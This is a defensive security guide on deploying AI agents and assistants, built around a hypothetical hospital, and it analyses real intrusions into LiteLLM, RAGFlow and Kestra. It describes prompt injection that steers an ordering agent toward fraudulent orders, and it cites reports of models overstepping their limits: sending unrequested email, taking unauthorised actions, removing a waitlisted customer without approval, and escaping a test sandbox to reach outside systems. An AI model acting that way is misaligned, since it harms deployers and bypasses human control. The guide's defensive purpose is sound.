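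*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) offers some support for dividing the work. In its tests, a permission check outside the models prevented unauthorised actions even after an attack had compromised the agent that reviewed them. The researchers tested the effect of that check with only one random seed, so the test needs repeating. A drawback of dividing the work is that isolating outside text, though effective, makes it harder for agents to combine information from several sources, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of such defences. For example, the hospital's ordering agent wouldn't receive a note in the catalogue that a dressing now contains latex.

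### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and systems to refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. The hospital could then cancel the ordering agent's access without locking out a clerk, and could tell from its logs whether the agent or a person had acted. Somebody has to create each account, decide its rights and remove it when the project ends. A separate identity doesn't stop an injected instruction, but it limits what the instruction can do if the account has few rights.

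Letting the agent use an employee's login takes less work, and NIST's *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and nobody can prove which of them took a given action. In Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under human identities. About two-thirds couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit sells identity software for programs, so it benefits from such findings. In another survey by an industry group, the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents.

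When an agent acts for somebody, the purchasing system also has to identify that person. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked industry how to handle this kind of delegation. NIST is still collecting comments on the project, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Meanwhile, the hospital can have the system record both identities and permit an action only if the agent and the clerk are both authorized to take it.

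Short-lived credentials are particularly useful for agents, which carry credentials between many tools and may leave them in settings files and logs. However, a job that outlasts its credential may stop after placing an order but before recording it, so the agent program must be able to resume without ordering twice. Expiry doesn't help against the catalogue attack, because the agent acts while its credential is still valid.

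### Permission for each tool and each action

A tool allow list determines which functions an agent can use. The ordering agent needs to search documents, look up stock and place orders. If the team removes both the tool for editing suppliers' records and the account's right to edit them, the thief's instruction fails. Removing the tool alone might not be enough if the agent has a general tool for running commands.

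Telling a model not to use a tool is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the tool. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B a tool for sending email when the user had asked only for a summary. The model sent a reply about half the time, and a version trained to resist prompt injection sent one in more than 85% of cases. Neither could have sent anything if the program had withheld the tool for summaries.

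An allow list prevents the agent from doing useful tasks that nobody foresaw. Booth and colleagues ask how to define the minimum necessary rights when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable. The hospital can start with three tools and add another when a clerk shows a need for it.

Permissions also have to stay current. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over one of its components and uses those permissions to reach account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Checking permissions for every action closes this gap and lets an administrator revoke a permission immediately. But each action takes slightly longer, and the agent has to stop if the permission service fails.

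An allow list of tools doesn't prevent an agent from placing a fraudulent order with a tool it is allowed to use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools are available, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call, such as the amount or the destination account, are permitted. Deployers have to add this check themselves.

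Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to check AI agents' actions. It refuses calls to any tool that has no rule, any restricted value outside its permitted set, and any payment above a ceiling. If repeating an action could cause harm, it also requires a trusted identifier that prevents duplicates. If the check itself fails, ScopeGate refuses the action.

In his test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that changed a payout account, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around ScopeGate succeeded. Another model, which was told the reason for each refusal, made 29 unauthorised attempts over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but with so small a sample, its true rate of refusing legitimate calls could still be about one in four.

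His related tests suggest that the choice of model also matters. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials and 15 flagship models in 19%, though results varied widely within each group. A deployer that picks a small model to fit its own hardware may see more attempts, but a check outside the model blocks them whichever model the deployer runs.

The hospital could set these rules for its ordering agent:

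| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Search documents or look up stock | Allow |
| Order a listed product from an approved supplier for up to 500 dollars | Allow, up to 2,000 dollars a day in total |
| Place an order above either limit | Ask a purchasing manager |
| Deliver to an address that isn't on the hospital's list | Refuse |
| Edit a supplier's record | Refuse; a clerk does this after phoning the supplier |
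| Anything else | Refuse and log |

Without the daily limit, an agent could place 100 orders of 500 dollars each and spend 50,000 dollars without human approval. A person must maintain the approved lists, because if the agent could add suppliers to them, a thief could use an injected passage to make it add him and then place an order with him.

Strict rules will sometimes block legitimate work, such as an urgent order from a new supplier during a shortage. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. For example, an agent that can't check whether a department head approved a refund can't tell a truthful email about the approval from a false one. Their argument is informal, but it applies to the hospital. Delaying an order for an hour is usually better than paying a thief, and a clerk can still place an urgent order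 by hand.

### Human approval for actions that nobody can undo

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. If it had needed approval to remove the customer, the user could have refused.

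Approval takes time and attention. If the hospital's agent places 60 orders a day and a manager spends two minutes on each, approvals take two hours a day. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If only orders that exceed the limits need approval, and there are five a day, the manager needs ten minutes and has a better chance of noticing an odd one.

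The approval page should show the supplier, amount and delivery address from the proposed call, because a model that has read an injected passage may summarise the order wrongly. The manager should approve the order through the purchasing system with their own login, so that the agent can't approve it.

### A separate zone for agents

The ordering agent should run in its own network zone, with connections only to the gateway, the document database and the purchasing system. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, and high-risk agents to run separately from the others. If an attacker takes control of the ordering agent, the zone keeps them from reaching the model store or a ward computer. The zone doesn't block harmful orders, because they travel over the permitted connection to the purchasing system.

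An agent that runs code needs tighter limits, such as a disposable container with no keys and no network access. These limits make it less useful, because its code can't download a missing library or fetch current data. Staff may prefer to run the agent on their own laptops, where it can reach their files and accounts. NIST expects local agents to remain in use and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a restricted environment on the laptop.

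Isolation can also fail. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models were working on a hacking benchmark. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do this. But the software that enforces a boundary needs patches too, and the agent's account should have few rights even inside its zone.

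### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

In Aembit's survey, 85% of organisations already used agents in production, and half used them for security or monitoring, which often involves sensitive systems. The survey doesn't show how many ignored the agencies' advice, because that depends on what each agent is allowed to do.

The agencies have good reasons for caution. Developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, standards for agent identity are unfinished, and tests of agents only partly reflect real conditions. David C says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Many organisations also lack the necessary controls. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 45% of security chiefs were confident they could authorise individual tool calls based on context and intent, though Okta sells products for managing identities.

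Some organisations use agents more widely because they save staff time, and limiting them to trivial tasks may bring too little benefit to justify the cost of securing them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) also reports numerous incidents in the United States in which attackers used agents to work faster and reach more targets. Defenders who examine every alert by hand may fall behind, although CISA first recommends closing exposed systems, patching and using strong login.

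The Australian Signals Directorate itself said in July that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and then expand. This is more permissive than the sentence in the May guidance that limits agents to low-risk tasks. But the May guidance also recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and requiring approval for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never to go beyond low-risk tasks. The limit makes most sense as a starting point. The agencies haven't dropped it, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still includes it.

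The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The hospital should classify each action the agent's account permits in this way. Small orders from approved suppliers could reasonably count as low-risk, because the agent can spend at most $2,000 a day without approval and the hospital can return most of the goods. Changing bank details and editing patient records are not low-risk, however well the agent performs in a trial.

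The agencies also advise organisations to consider simpler solutions to repetitive tasks. The purchasing system could reorder dressings whenever stock falls below a set level. This requires no language model, so a hidden passage would have nothing to influence. The hospital should try that first and consider an agent only for work that a fixed rule can't do, such as finding a substitute when a product is out of stock.

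## Detecting an intrusion and cutting off access

A permission check can refuse a fraudulent order from the hospital's purchasing agent, but the deployer still has to detect the thief who caused it and cut off his access. NSA and its partners ask deployers to have tools that identify attempts at unauthorised access, a detection system that helps staff prioritise incidents, and a way to block a suspected user immediately. In a major incident, the deployer should be able to disconnect all inbound connections to the AI system.

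Cutting inbound connections won't always be enough. Intruders often make a machine they control open a connection to their own server, then send commands back over it. A firewall treats those commands as replies and lets them through, so the hospital also needs a quick way to cut outbound connections.

### Which records to keep

A log is a program's record of events, such as logins and failed requests. The agencies want logs of the AI system's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. In the hospital's assistant, the intermediate states include the passages the chat application retrieved from the document database. The team also needs logs from the machines and the network, because an intruder who runs commands on the gateway may never query the model.

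| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | One address trying many accounts; a nurse's account on an unfamiliar computer | A thief who uses a stolen session and never logs in |
| Gateway requests | A key that makes ten times its usual number of requests | Use of the provider's key from outside the hospital |
| Process starts | A program on the inference server that doesn't belong there | Code that runs inside a program already running |
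| Outbound connections | A large upload; a server contacting an unknown address | Data that leaves in the reply to an attacker's request |
| Configuration changes | A new administrator, a new key, or a login check that someone turned off | Changes that an intruder makes directly to the program's files |
| Prompts, passages and answers | A planted passage and the answers it affected | The purpose of an ordinary-looking question |

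A small team can't set all this up at once. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from eight other countries, ranks log sources by priority. Critical systems and data that attackers are likely to target come first, followed by internet-facing services and login servers, and staff computers are tenth. The hospital could start with the gateway and the document database, then add the staff login service.

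Every machine should set its clock from the same source, or the team won't be able to put events in order. The chat application should also give each question an identifier that the database, gateway and inference server record. Without one, the team would have to match a nurse's question to a gateway entry by time alone.

Some intruders delete the logs on a machine they have taken over, so each server should immediately send its log entries to a central log server in a separate zone. The AI servers should be able to add entries there but not change or remove them. CISA gives similar advice, and NSA and its partners call for log backups that nobody can alter. An intruder can still stop a server from sending entries, so the team should set an alarm for any server that stops sending them.

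The hospital should keep most of these records for a long time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it does obvious harm. The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a guide to responding to automated attacks, sets a minimum of 90 days for login and administrative logs, which could be too short to show how such malware got in. If the hospital's systems produce 2,000,000 entries a day at 500 bytes each, 18 months of logs take up about 550 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

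### The privacy cost of storing prompts

The hospital can easily store about 100 megabytes of questions and passages a day, but some of the questions include patient details. Logging them creates a collection of patient information that is worth stealing and that IT staff can search, even though they have no part in the patients' care.

Staff may also ask fewer questions if they think a manager reads them. A nurse who is embarrassed about not knowing an isolation procedure might guess instead of asking, which could harm a patient.

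The hospital could keep the full text for 30 days, encrypted, and require two people to approve any access and record the reason. It could keep a smaller record for 18 months of who asked each question, when, and the identifiers of the passages the model received. If somebody discovers a planted passage after six months, the hospital can find everyone whose question retrieved it, provided it has kept old versions of the documents. But once it has deleted the text of the questions, it can't tell which patient details in them an intruder could have read.

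Removing patient numbers before storage helps, though names and descriptions will remain. Data protection law may set further limits, so the hospital's privacy officer should approve these periods.

### Signatures, baselines and decoys

The simplest way to detect an attack is to search the logs for a signature, a pattern known from earlier attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an open-source program in which language models direct hacking tools. Attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including healthcare. Some of its web requests include the word "artex" in the user agent, a label sent with each request. Searching for that word takes seconds and will rarely flag legitimate requests.

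However, attackers can change the label. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that they may do so after their first look around a target. It also lists internet addresses from past attacks, but advises organisations to investigate them before blocking them, because a cloud company may since have given an address to a harmless customer. Signatures also cannot detect a method that nobody has seen before.

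To catch new attack methods, a team can record normal activity for some weeks and set alarms for departures from it. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests looking for logins from unusual devices, large downloads, cleared logs, and machines that contact others they don't normally use. The FBI adds signs of automated attacks, such as bursts of traffic, rapid changes to requests that have just failed, and the use of newly discovered credentials. Changing the user agent won't hide this behaviour. An attacker can hide it by slowing down, but then loses some of the benefit of automation.

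Any of these signs can have an innocent cause. A nurse covering a colleague's night shift may log in at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar ward. An intruder's activity can also look normal if it had already begun when the team recorded the baseline.

A decoy key avoids most false alarms. The team could put a fake gateway key among the gateway's environment variables, where the credential-stealing program that InferD recorded would look for it. No program needs this key, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of theft. But the hospital's gateway isn't reachable from the internet, so the fake key would expose only a thief who tried it from inside the network. To catch a thief who uses stolen keys elsewhere, the hospital would need a decoy key from its outside provider, with a spending limit near zero and an alert for any attempted use.

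Decoys such as fake keys take little effort to set up, but an attacker may never find them or may recognise them as traps. The team also needs a private list of its decoys, or a colleague might find a fake key and use it in good faith.

The hospital's firewall rules provide a similar signal at no extra cost. The team has listed every connection that the AI servers need, so a blocked connection between two of these servers is worth investigating. It means that somebody made a mistake or an intruder is exploring the network.

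### What stands out on an AI server

Monitoring software can arrange running programs, called processes, in a tree that shows which process started which. An inference server usually starts a few worker processes when it loads the model, and may keep the same ones for weeks. If it starts a shell, a program for entering operating-system commands, the team should investigate at once. A new shell on a programmer's laptop would be much weaker evidence of an intrusion, because one may open there every few minutes.

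Some inference servers legitimately run a compiler when they load a new model, and a container may use a shell to check that its program is still working. The team can permit those exact commands and treat any other shell or compiler commands as suspicious. Monitoring process starts won't catch malicious code that runs inside the inference server's existing process, as code in a pickle file can when the server loads it. It also works poorly for an agent that writes and runs code, because such an agent starts shells in normal use.

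The text of prompts is much harder to judge, because hospital staff ask about subjects as varied as rotas, contracts and overdoses, and their questions change with events. During a measles outbreak, a detector that compared questions with last month's would flag those about measles just when staff most needed answers.

Counting questions is more useful than judging their content. NSA and its partners advise deployers to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may come from an automated attack. They also recommend alerts for "oracle-style" attempts, in which an attacker sends many queries to learn how the model behaves. An account that sends 300 questions in an hour, or the same question with small changes, deserves attention, though an attacker who sends 20 a day will probably escape notice.

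### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that five of the hospital's 2,000,000 daily events are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones. These invented figures describe a very good detector, but it still produces mostly false alarms:

- Real alarms: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 a day
- False alarms: 1,999,995 × 0.001 = about 2,000 a day
- Precision, the share of alarms that are real: 4.95 ÷ 2,004.95 = about 0.25%

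Only about one alarm in 400 is real, because innocent events are far more common than malicious ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs 21 people on eight-hour shifts to do the 167 hours of checking each day, and a small team would soon stop checking the alarms.

The team could wait to act until a second signal of the same quality flags the same event. If the two signals make their errors independently, the second wrongly flags only 0.1% of the 2,000 false alarms, or about two a day. The pair still catches 4.9 of the five malicious events, so precision rises to about 70%.

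Real signals are rarely independent. A harmless software update can set off two alarms by starting an unfamiliar process and opening an unfamiliar connection. If the second signal flags 20% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%, the team has 400 to check each day and precision is 1.2%. Signals can also miss the same attack. A thief who uses a manager's login during office hours may look normal in both the login and gateway records.

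The best pairs therefore produce false alarms for different reasons. An unexpected shell on the gateway and the use of a decoy key are unlikely to have the same innocent explanation, although a test by the hospital's own security staff could cause both.

The team can also make a detector less sensitive, because an intrusion usually involves several events and the team needs to catch only one of them. Suppose this setting catches half of malicious events and flags 0.001% of innocent ones, which produces about 20 false alarms a day. If the five malicious events belong to one intrusion and the detector's misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. But an attack that hides one event from the detector may hide the others too, so the real chance could be much lower.

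### Agreeing on containment in advance

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents to automate intrusions. According to CISA, these agents make attackers faster without changing their methods or the flaws they exploit. CISA wants organisations to name the people who may carry out containment, and to approve and test those actions before an incident. Staff should rehearse plans for several kinds of attack, including those involving stolen identities, exposed keys or misused API permissions. They should also practise quickly collecting evidence such as copies of disks and memory.

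CISA's brief advice applies to IT systems in general and doesn't specify which actions to approve beforehand or how quickly to complete them. The FBI announced its Countershift programme a day later (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*), and the programme's first guide is more detailed. The FBI cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of another firm's cases, data theft began within 72 minutes. These cases may not be typical, but waiting for a morning meeting to approve a response is clearly too slow.

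The FBI advises each organisation to write down what happens automatically, what the on-call responder may do without asking, and who decides on anything that could interrupt an essential service. It recommends starting with narrow automatic actions that staff can reverse.

The precision of an alarm should determine whether it can trigger an automatic block. Letting the single detector block accounts could cause about 2,000 mistaken blocks a day at the hospital. Use of a decoy key is a much safer trigger. Even then, the automatic action should be small, such as cutting the affected server's outbound connections. An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can cause one deliberately, leaving staff without the assistant.

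### The hospital's disconnection procedure

The on-call IT responder can block a login, cancel a gateway key or cut the AI servers' outbound connections without asking anyone. Only the person accountable for the assistant's security, or a named deputy, may order a full disconnection. If neither answers within ten minutes, the responder may order it.

That is a lot of authority for a junior member of staff at night, but the assistant only helps people find documents, so an unnecessary shutdown would do little harm. The hospital shouldn't give the same authority over its patient records system, where a shutdown could endanger patients. The accountable person should write down the conditions for disconnecting the assistant, such as an unexplained shell, the use of a decoy key, or a changed model file.

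For a full disconnection, the responder works through these steps:

| Step | Action | What it stops | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block outbound connections from the AI zones to the internet, including lookups of outside names | Uploads, and commands from the intruder's server | None while the local model works |
| 2 | Cancel the outside provider's key through the provider's website | Use of a copied key from anywhere | None, because the fallback is normally off |
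| 3 | Close the reverse proxy to staff and end all open sessions | Use of stolen logins; further wrong answers | The assistant stops |
| 4 | Block connections between AI servers, and allow administration from one clean workstation only | Movement from one server to another | None beyond step 3 |
| 5 | Pause the indexing job and the deletion of logs | Loss of evidence; changes to the document database | None beyond step 3 |

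If the intruder may have altered the model or the documents, the responder should do step 3 first, because a nurse could act on a false answer in the meantime. If the evidence shows only a stolen login for one account, blocking that account and ending its sessions may be enough. If the hospital has started using the ordering agent, the responder must also block the agent's account in the purchasing system.

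A new firewall rule may affect only new connections, so the responder also has to clear the ones already open, except the connection to the log server, which should stay open throughout. The FBI warns that blocking new logins to an account may not end a session already open. The hospital's chat application may keep its own record of who is logged in, so disabling an account in the staff login service could leave a thief connected.

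While the assistant is down, staff search the file share themselves. Each ward keeps a printed copy of the urgent infection-control procedures and the infection-control team's phone number. The hospital shouldn't switch to the outside provider, because staff questions would pass through a gateway that the intruder may control. A notice on the assistant's page should tell staff what to use instead and remind them not to put patient details into public chatbots.

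The responder should leave the affected machines running but isolated, because switching them off erases their memory. Before anyone restarts or replaces a machine, the team saves:

- a copy of its memory and disk, including a container's temporary files, which disappear when someone replaces the container
- logs from the firewall, outbound proxy, login service, gateway and document database
- the current settings, and lists of all accounts and keys
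- the hashes of the model files and a copy of the document database
- a note of who did what during the disconnection, with times.

The team stores these copies away from the AI zones and records their hashes so it can later show that nobody changed them. Collecting the evidence may take most of a day, and managers will want the assistant back sooner. But if the team skips this step, it may never find out how the intruder got in, and could restart a system with the same vulnerability.

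Once the servers are isolated and the team has saved the lists of accounts and keys, it cancels every credential the intruder could have read. For a break-in at the gateway, that includes the master key, the team keys, the password for the gateway's own database, the private key for its certificate and its login to the secret store. If the intruder reached other machines, the team also cancels the document database keys and the indexing job's file-share account. It removes any accounts or keys it doesn't recognise.

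Cancelling old keys is urgent, but the team should rebuild the machines before creating new keys, because altered code like that in the RAGFlow intrusion could copy them.

NSA and its partners want deployers to be able to return quickly to the last known good version. The team has to establish when the intrusion began before it chooses a backup, because a recent one may include the intruder's changes. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls for verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. That guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, but the hospital should do the same for the whole assistant by fixing the weakness the intruder used, confirming that the old keys no longer work, and having the accountable person approve the restart in writing.

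The team should rehearse the procedure twice a year, including once at night. A simple exercise from the FBI tests the part most likely to fail. Someone logs in with a practice account and leaves the session open, the responder blocks the account, and the team checks that the session ends and that other staff can still use the assistant.

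## Three real intrusions, followed control by control

A rehearsal tests the hospital's controls against an attack its own staff invented. Microsoft's August 2026 report describes real attacks on a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow document system and a Kestra workflow service, in enough detail to examine which controls would have helped.

### What Microsoft saw and what it inferred

Microsoft had records of the programs that started on the affected machines and the connections they opened, so it observed the theft of keys, the mining programs and the altered files. It did not observe how the intruders got in and had to infer that from what happened next.

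For LiteLLM, Microsoft "assesses with high confidence that initial access likely occurred" through the exposed gateway. The word "likely" means another entry point is possible. Microsoft names two published flaws that fit the evidence, but doesn't say it saw anyone use them. For RAGFlow, it has high confidence that the intruder came through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw the intruder used. It lists four candidates, all of which would run inside the same process, so the records couldn't show which one was used. For Kestra, Microsoft expresses high confidence in one specific login-bypass flaw in the case description, but lists that flaw only as relevant context in the summary table.

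Microsoft recommends its own Defender products for detecting these attacks, and its published log searches are written for Defender. But other monitoring software can record the same events, and a deployer can close management interfaces and restrict outbound traffic without buying anything from Microsoft.

The report doesn't explain how Microsoft chose these cases or how many others it investigated, and it has no comparison group of similar systems that intruders failed to enter. If 95% of all AI gateways had no outbound rules, three picked at random would all lack them 86% of the time, so finding that three hacked systems lacked them would be almost no evidence that the rules work. Further reports from security companies don't solve this problem. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes gateways that intruders used for mining,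 but those attacks also succeeded. The case for each control below therefore rests on how the attack worked. For example, blocking a program's connections prevents it from downloading anything.

### The LiteLLM gateway, stage by stage

The suspected way in was LiteLLM's feature for testing outside tools, which attackers also tried on the InferD decoy. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the test functions required a valid key but didn't check whether it belonged to an administrator, so anyone with an ordinary team key could run commands on the gateway's machine.

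In April, LiteLLM announced a fix in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) and told users that nobody could exploit the flaw without logging in. A deployer that trusted everyone with a key could reasonably have put off the update. But LiteLLM is built on Starlette, a library for Python web services that had a flaw of its own. A malformed request could cause the login check to use one address and the code that carried out the request to use another. On 1 June, Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) confirmed that the two flaws together let someone without a key run commands. Microsoft thinks the intruder probably got in this way.

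Once inside, the intruder read the environment variables of the gateway's main process and picked out values that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. His program tried three ways of sending them out, in case one was missing or blocked. Removing a single download tool from the machine would therefore have done little to stop this, whereas a network rule would have applied to all three methods.

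He then downloaded a program into a temporary folder, gave it the name of the Python interpreter and started it with settings that made it look like a routine system service. He had a second download route ready in case the first failed. The program checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password and looked for rival mining software. To prepare for mining, the intruder loaded a part of the operating system that lets programs adjust the processor for speed, and deleted rival miners' scheduled jobs.

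The gateway's database was a separate service in Microsoft's cloud. The intruder took its address and password from the environment variables and copied two tables, one with the settings for each model and one with the keys the gateway had issued. He sent the records out in small pieces. Finally, he added his own key to the list of keys accepted for remote login to a service account, and marked some of his files so that an ordinary delete command would fail.

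Microsoft doesn't report which controls this organisation had, so the table shows what could have helped at each stage.

| Stage | Could have prevented it | Could have limited it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry through the exposed gateway | No route from the internet to the gateway; fixed versions of LiteLLM and Starlette | A separate zone for the gateway; an account with few rights | The gateway starts a shell or a new Python process |
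| Reading keys from the environment | Fetching keys directly from a secret store | A separate key for each application, with a spending cap | A process reads the gateway's environment; someone tries a decoy key |
| Payload delivery | Outbound connections only to listed destinations | Temporary folders that can't run programs | A connection to a bare numeric address; a new program in a temporary folder |
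| Mining preparation | No administrator rights in the container | A limit on processor use; no route to a mining service | The operating system loads an unusual module; the processor stays busy |
| Database access with the stolen password | Keeping the database password out of the environment | Keeping provider keys in a secret store instead of the database | A process other than the gateway's own connects to the database |
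| Persistence | A read-only file system; no remote login for service accounts | Remote login only from administrators' workstations; rebuilding the machine from a clean copy | A new login key or scheduled job; outbound calls at regular intervals |

Several of these controls offer less protection than they seem to. Microsoft recommends putting the database behind a private endpoint, which would stop a thief from using the stolen password from outside the network. But this intruder queried the database from the gateway's machine, and the database has to accept connections from there. Restricting the gateway's database account to the tables it needs wouldn't have protected the keys either, because the gateway needs the tables that hold them.

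Encrypting the stored provider keys may not have helped. LiteLLM encrypts them with a "salt key", which operators often supply as another environment variable. An intruder who reads the environment variables can then get both the salt key and the database password. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* tells operators to put the salt key in a secret store and not to change it once they have stored credentials. After a theft, the operator therefore has to cancel the provider keys instead of changing the salt key.

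Mining is the easiest stage to notice, because the machine slows down and the electricity or cloud bill rises. By then the attacker has already stolen the keys. An operator who only deletes the mining program leaves the attacker with working keys and a remote login.

### RAGFlow and the keys that administrators typed in

In the RAGFlow case, the first sign came several days before anyone ran code. An outsider supplied a web address, and the server fetched it, contacting a service that security testers and attackers use to check whether a server will open connections for them. This started no new process, so an alarm for unexpected shells would not have gone off. A log of outbound connections would have shown the request, and a firewall that allowed only listed destinations would have blocked and recorded it.

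The probe used shared scanning infrastructure and the later theft used a different server, so different people may have been behind them. Many probes also lead to nothing. But a document system has little reason to contact an unknown testing service, so someone should investigate when it does, even if most such alarms are harmless.

Later, the intruder added the code that copied administrators' provider keys. It loaded whenever RAGFlow started and suppressed its own error messages, so the settings page kept working even if the copying failed. Microsoft found no mining program in this case, although its summary of all the cases lists making money from computing power among the aims it saw.

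A secret store wouldn't have protected a key that an administrator typed into the altered page. Besides running such a program from a read-only file system, the hospital can compare the program's files every night with those in the developer's release, as it does with its model files. The comparison should run from another machine, because an intruder who controls the server could alter a checking program there.

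### Kestra and the container control socket

Kestra is built to run jobs, so an intruder who gets past its login doesn't need another flaw to run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) describes the flaw Microsoft suspects. Kestra left one settings page open to callers without a login, but it checked only part of the page's address, so other requests could also get through without one.

The intruder then requested the other containers' environment variables through the container control socket. A firewall between network zones can't detect such a request, because it never leaves the machine. Docker, whose software provides the socket, warns that only trusted users should control it.

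Docker doesn't give containers this access by default, so someone has to add it, perhaps by copying an example. Kestra's *Rootless Container Deployment with Podman Compose* includes a configuration that connects the socket and runs Kestra as root, with a comment that the root setting is for development only. Some Kestra jobs need the socket to start containers. A deployer that needs those jobs can add a separate machine for them, with no other programs or secrets on it, so that an intruder who takes over the socket there will find little to read.

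Alerting on unexpected shells works well on a LiteLLM gateway but poorly on Kestra, which may start shells routinely. Better signals on Kestra are a job that nobody on the team created and any request to the control socket from a job that doesn't manage containers.

The intruder also saved some of the data he collected in Kestra's key-value store, where jobs keep small pieces of information. Anyone who could still get past the login could presumably have read it there. Data that leaves this way travels in replies to inbound requests, so outbound rules wouldn't stop it.

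### The controls that recur, and how each could fail alone

Closing the route from the internet would have blocked the suspected entry in all three cases. It also works against unknown flaws, which matters for RAGFlow because Microsoft still can't say what to patch. It doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network. InfoQ (2026) notes that AI services on internal and laboratory networks often lack the reverse proxy that production systems have. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security audits, explains in *BADHOST* (2026) that common reverse proxies by default reject the malformed requests that exploit the Starlette flaw.

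The hospital's gateway accepts connections from the chat application, so an intruder in that application could have tried the same attack without a stolen key, and the firewall would have allowed the connection. The filter in front of the gateway therefore has to reject malformed requests and pass on only ordinary questions.

Outbound rules could also have limited all three intrusions by blocking the LiteLLM intruder's downloads and uploads, the RAGFlow probe, and the connection from Kestra to a mining service. They wouldn't have stopped the intruders from running code and reading secrets on the machine, or stopped anyone from collecting data through Kestra's own interface.

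If Microsoft is right about the entry points, the LiteLLM and Kestra intruders both bypassed the login check, so a longer key or a second factor would not have stopped them. Logins still matter, because without them the intruders could have got in without exploiting a flaw.

Patching quickly would have helped if the fixes existed when the intruders arrived, but Microsoft doesn't date the intrusions. Kestra's flaw became public on 26 June, with fixed versions available. A deployer that waited for CISA to confirm attacks would have patched more than two months later. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), CISA added flaws in Kestra and Starlette to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, a week after Microsoft's report. OSTIF reminds operators to update the copies of Starlette inside their containers.

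Installing updates also carries risk. Checking the signature on October's malicious LiteLLM release wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the company's own release system had signed it, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. Outbound rules could have stopped that version from sending stolen credentials to an unknown server, so they also protect a deployer that installs updates quickly.

Moving keys out of environment variables would have reduced the losses at LiteLLM and possibly Kestra. LiteLLM tells operators in its production guide to keep the master key in a secret manager, but also to pass it to the program as an environment variable, which is where the intruder looked. Operators can stop the settings page from accepting that key as a password, but a stolen key would still work for requests sent by programs.

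### What a developer's threat model could have named

A threat model could have included the fact that LiteLLM's test functions run commands supplied by the caller, and that only a login check stops unauthorised callers from using them, even though it could not have listed the Starlette flaw before somebody found it. A deployer that read this could have blocked those functions before any flaw was found. The hospital would lose nothing by blocking them, since its assistant uses no outside tools.

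LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security*, which is close to a threat model, sorts attacks into tampering with its releases, access to protected data without a login, and logged-in users exceeding their rights. The company pays outsiders only for reports of the first two kinds. Its April account classed the test functions as a problem that only logged-in users could exploit. A flaw in Starlette then let attackers use them to break in without a login, although the functions hadn't changed. A threat model should therefore name the outside code that each defence relies on, so that a deployer knows to reconsider the defence when that code fails.

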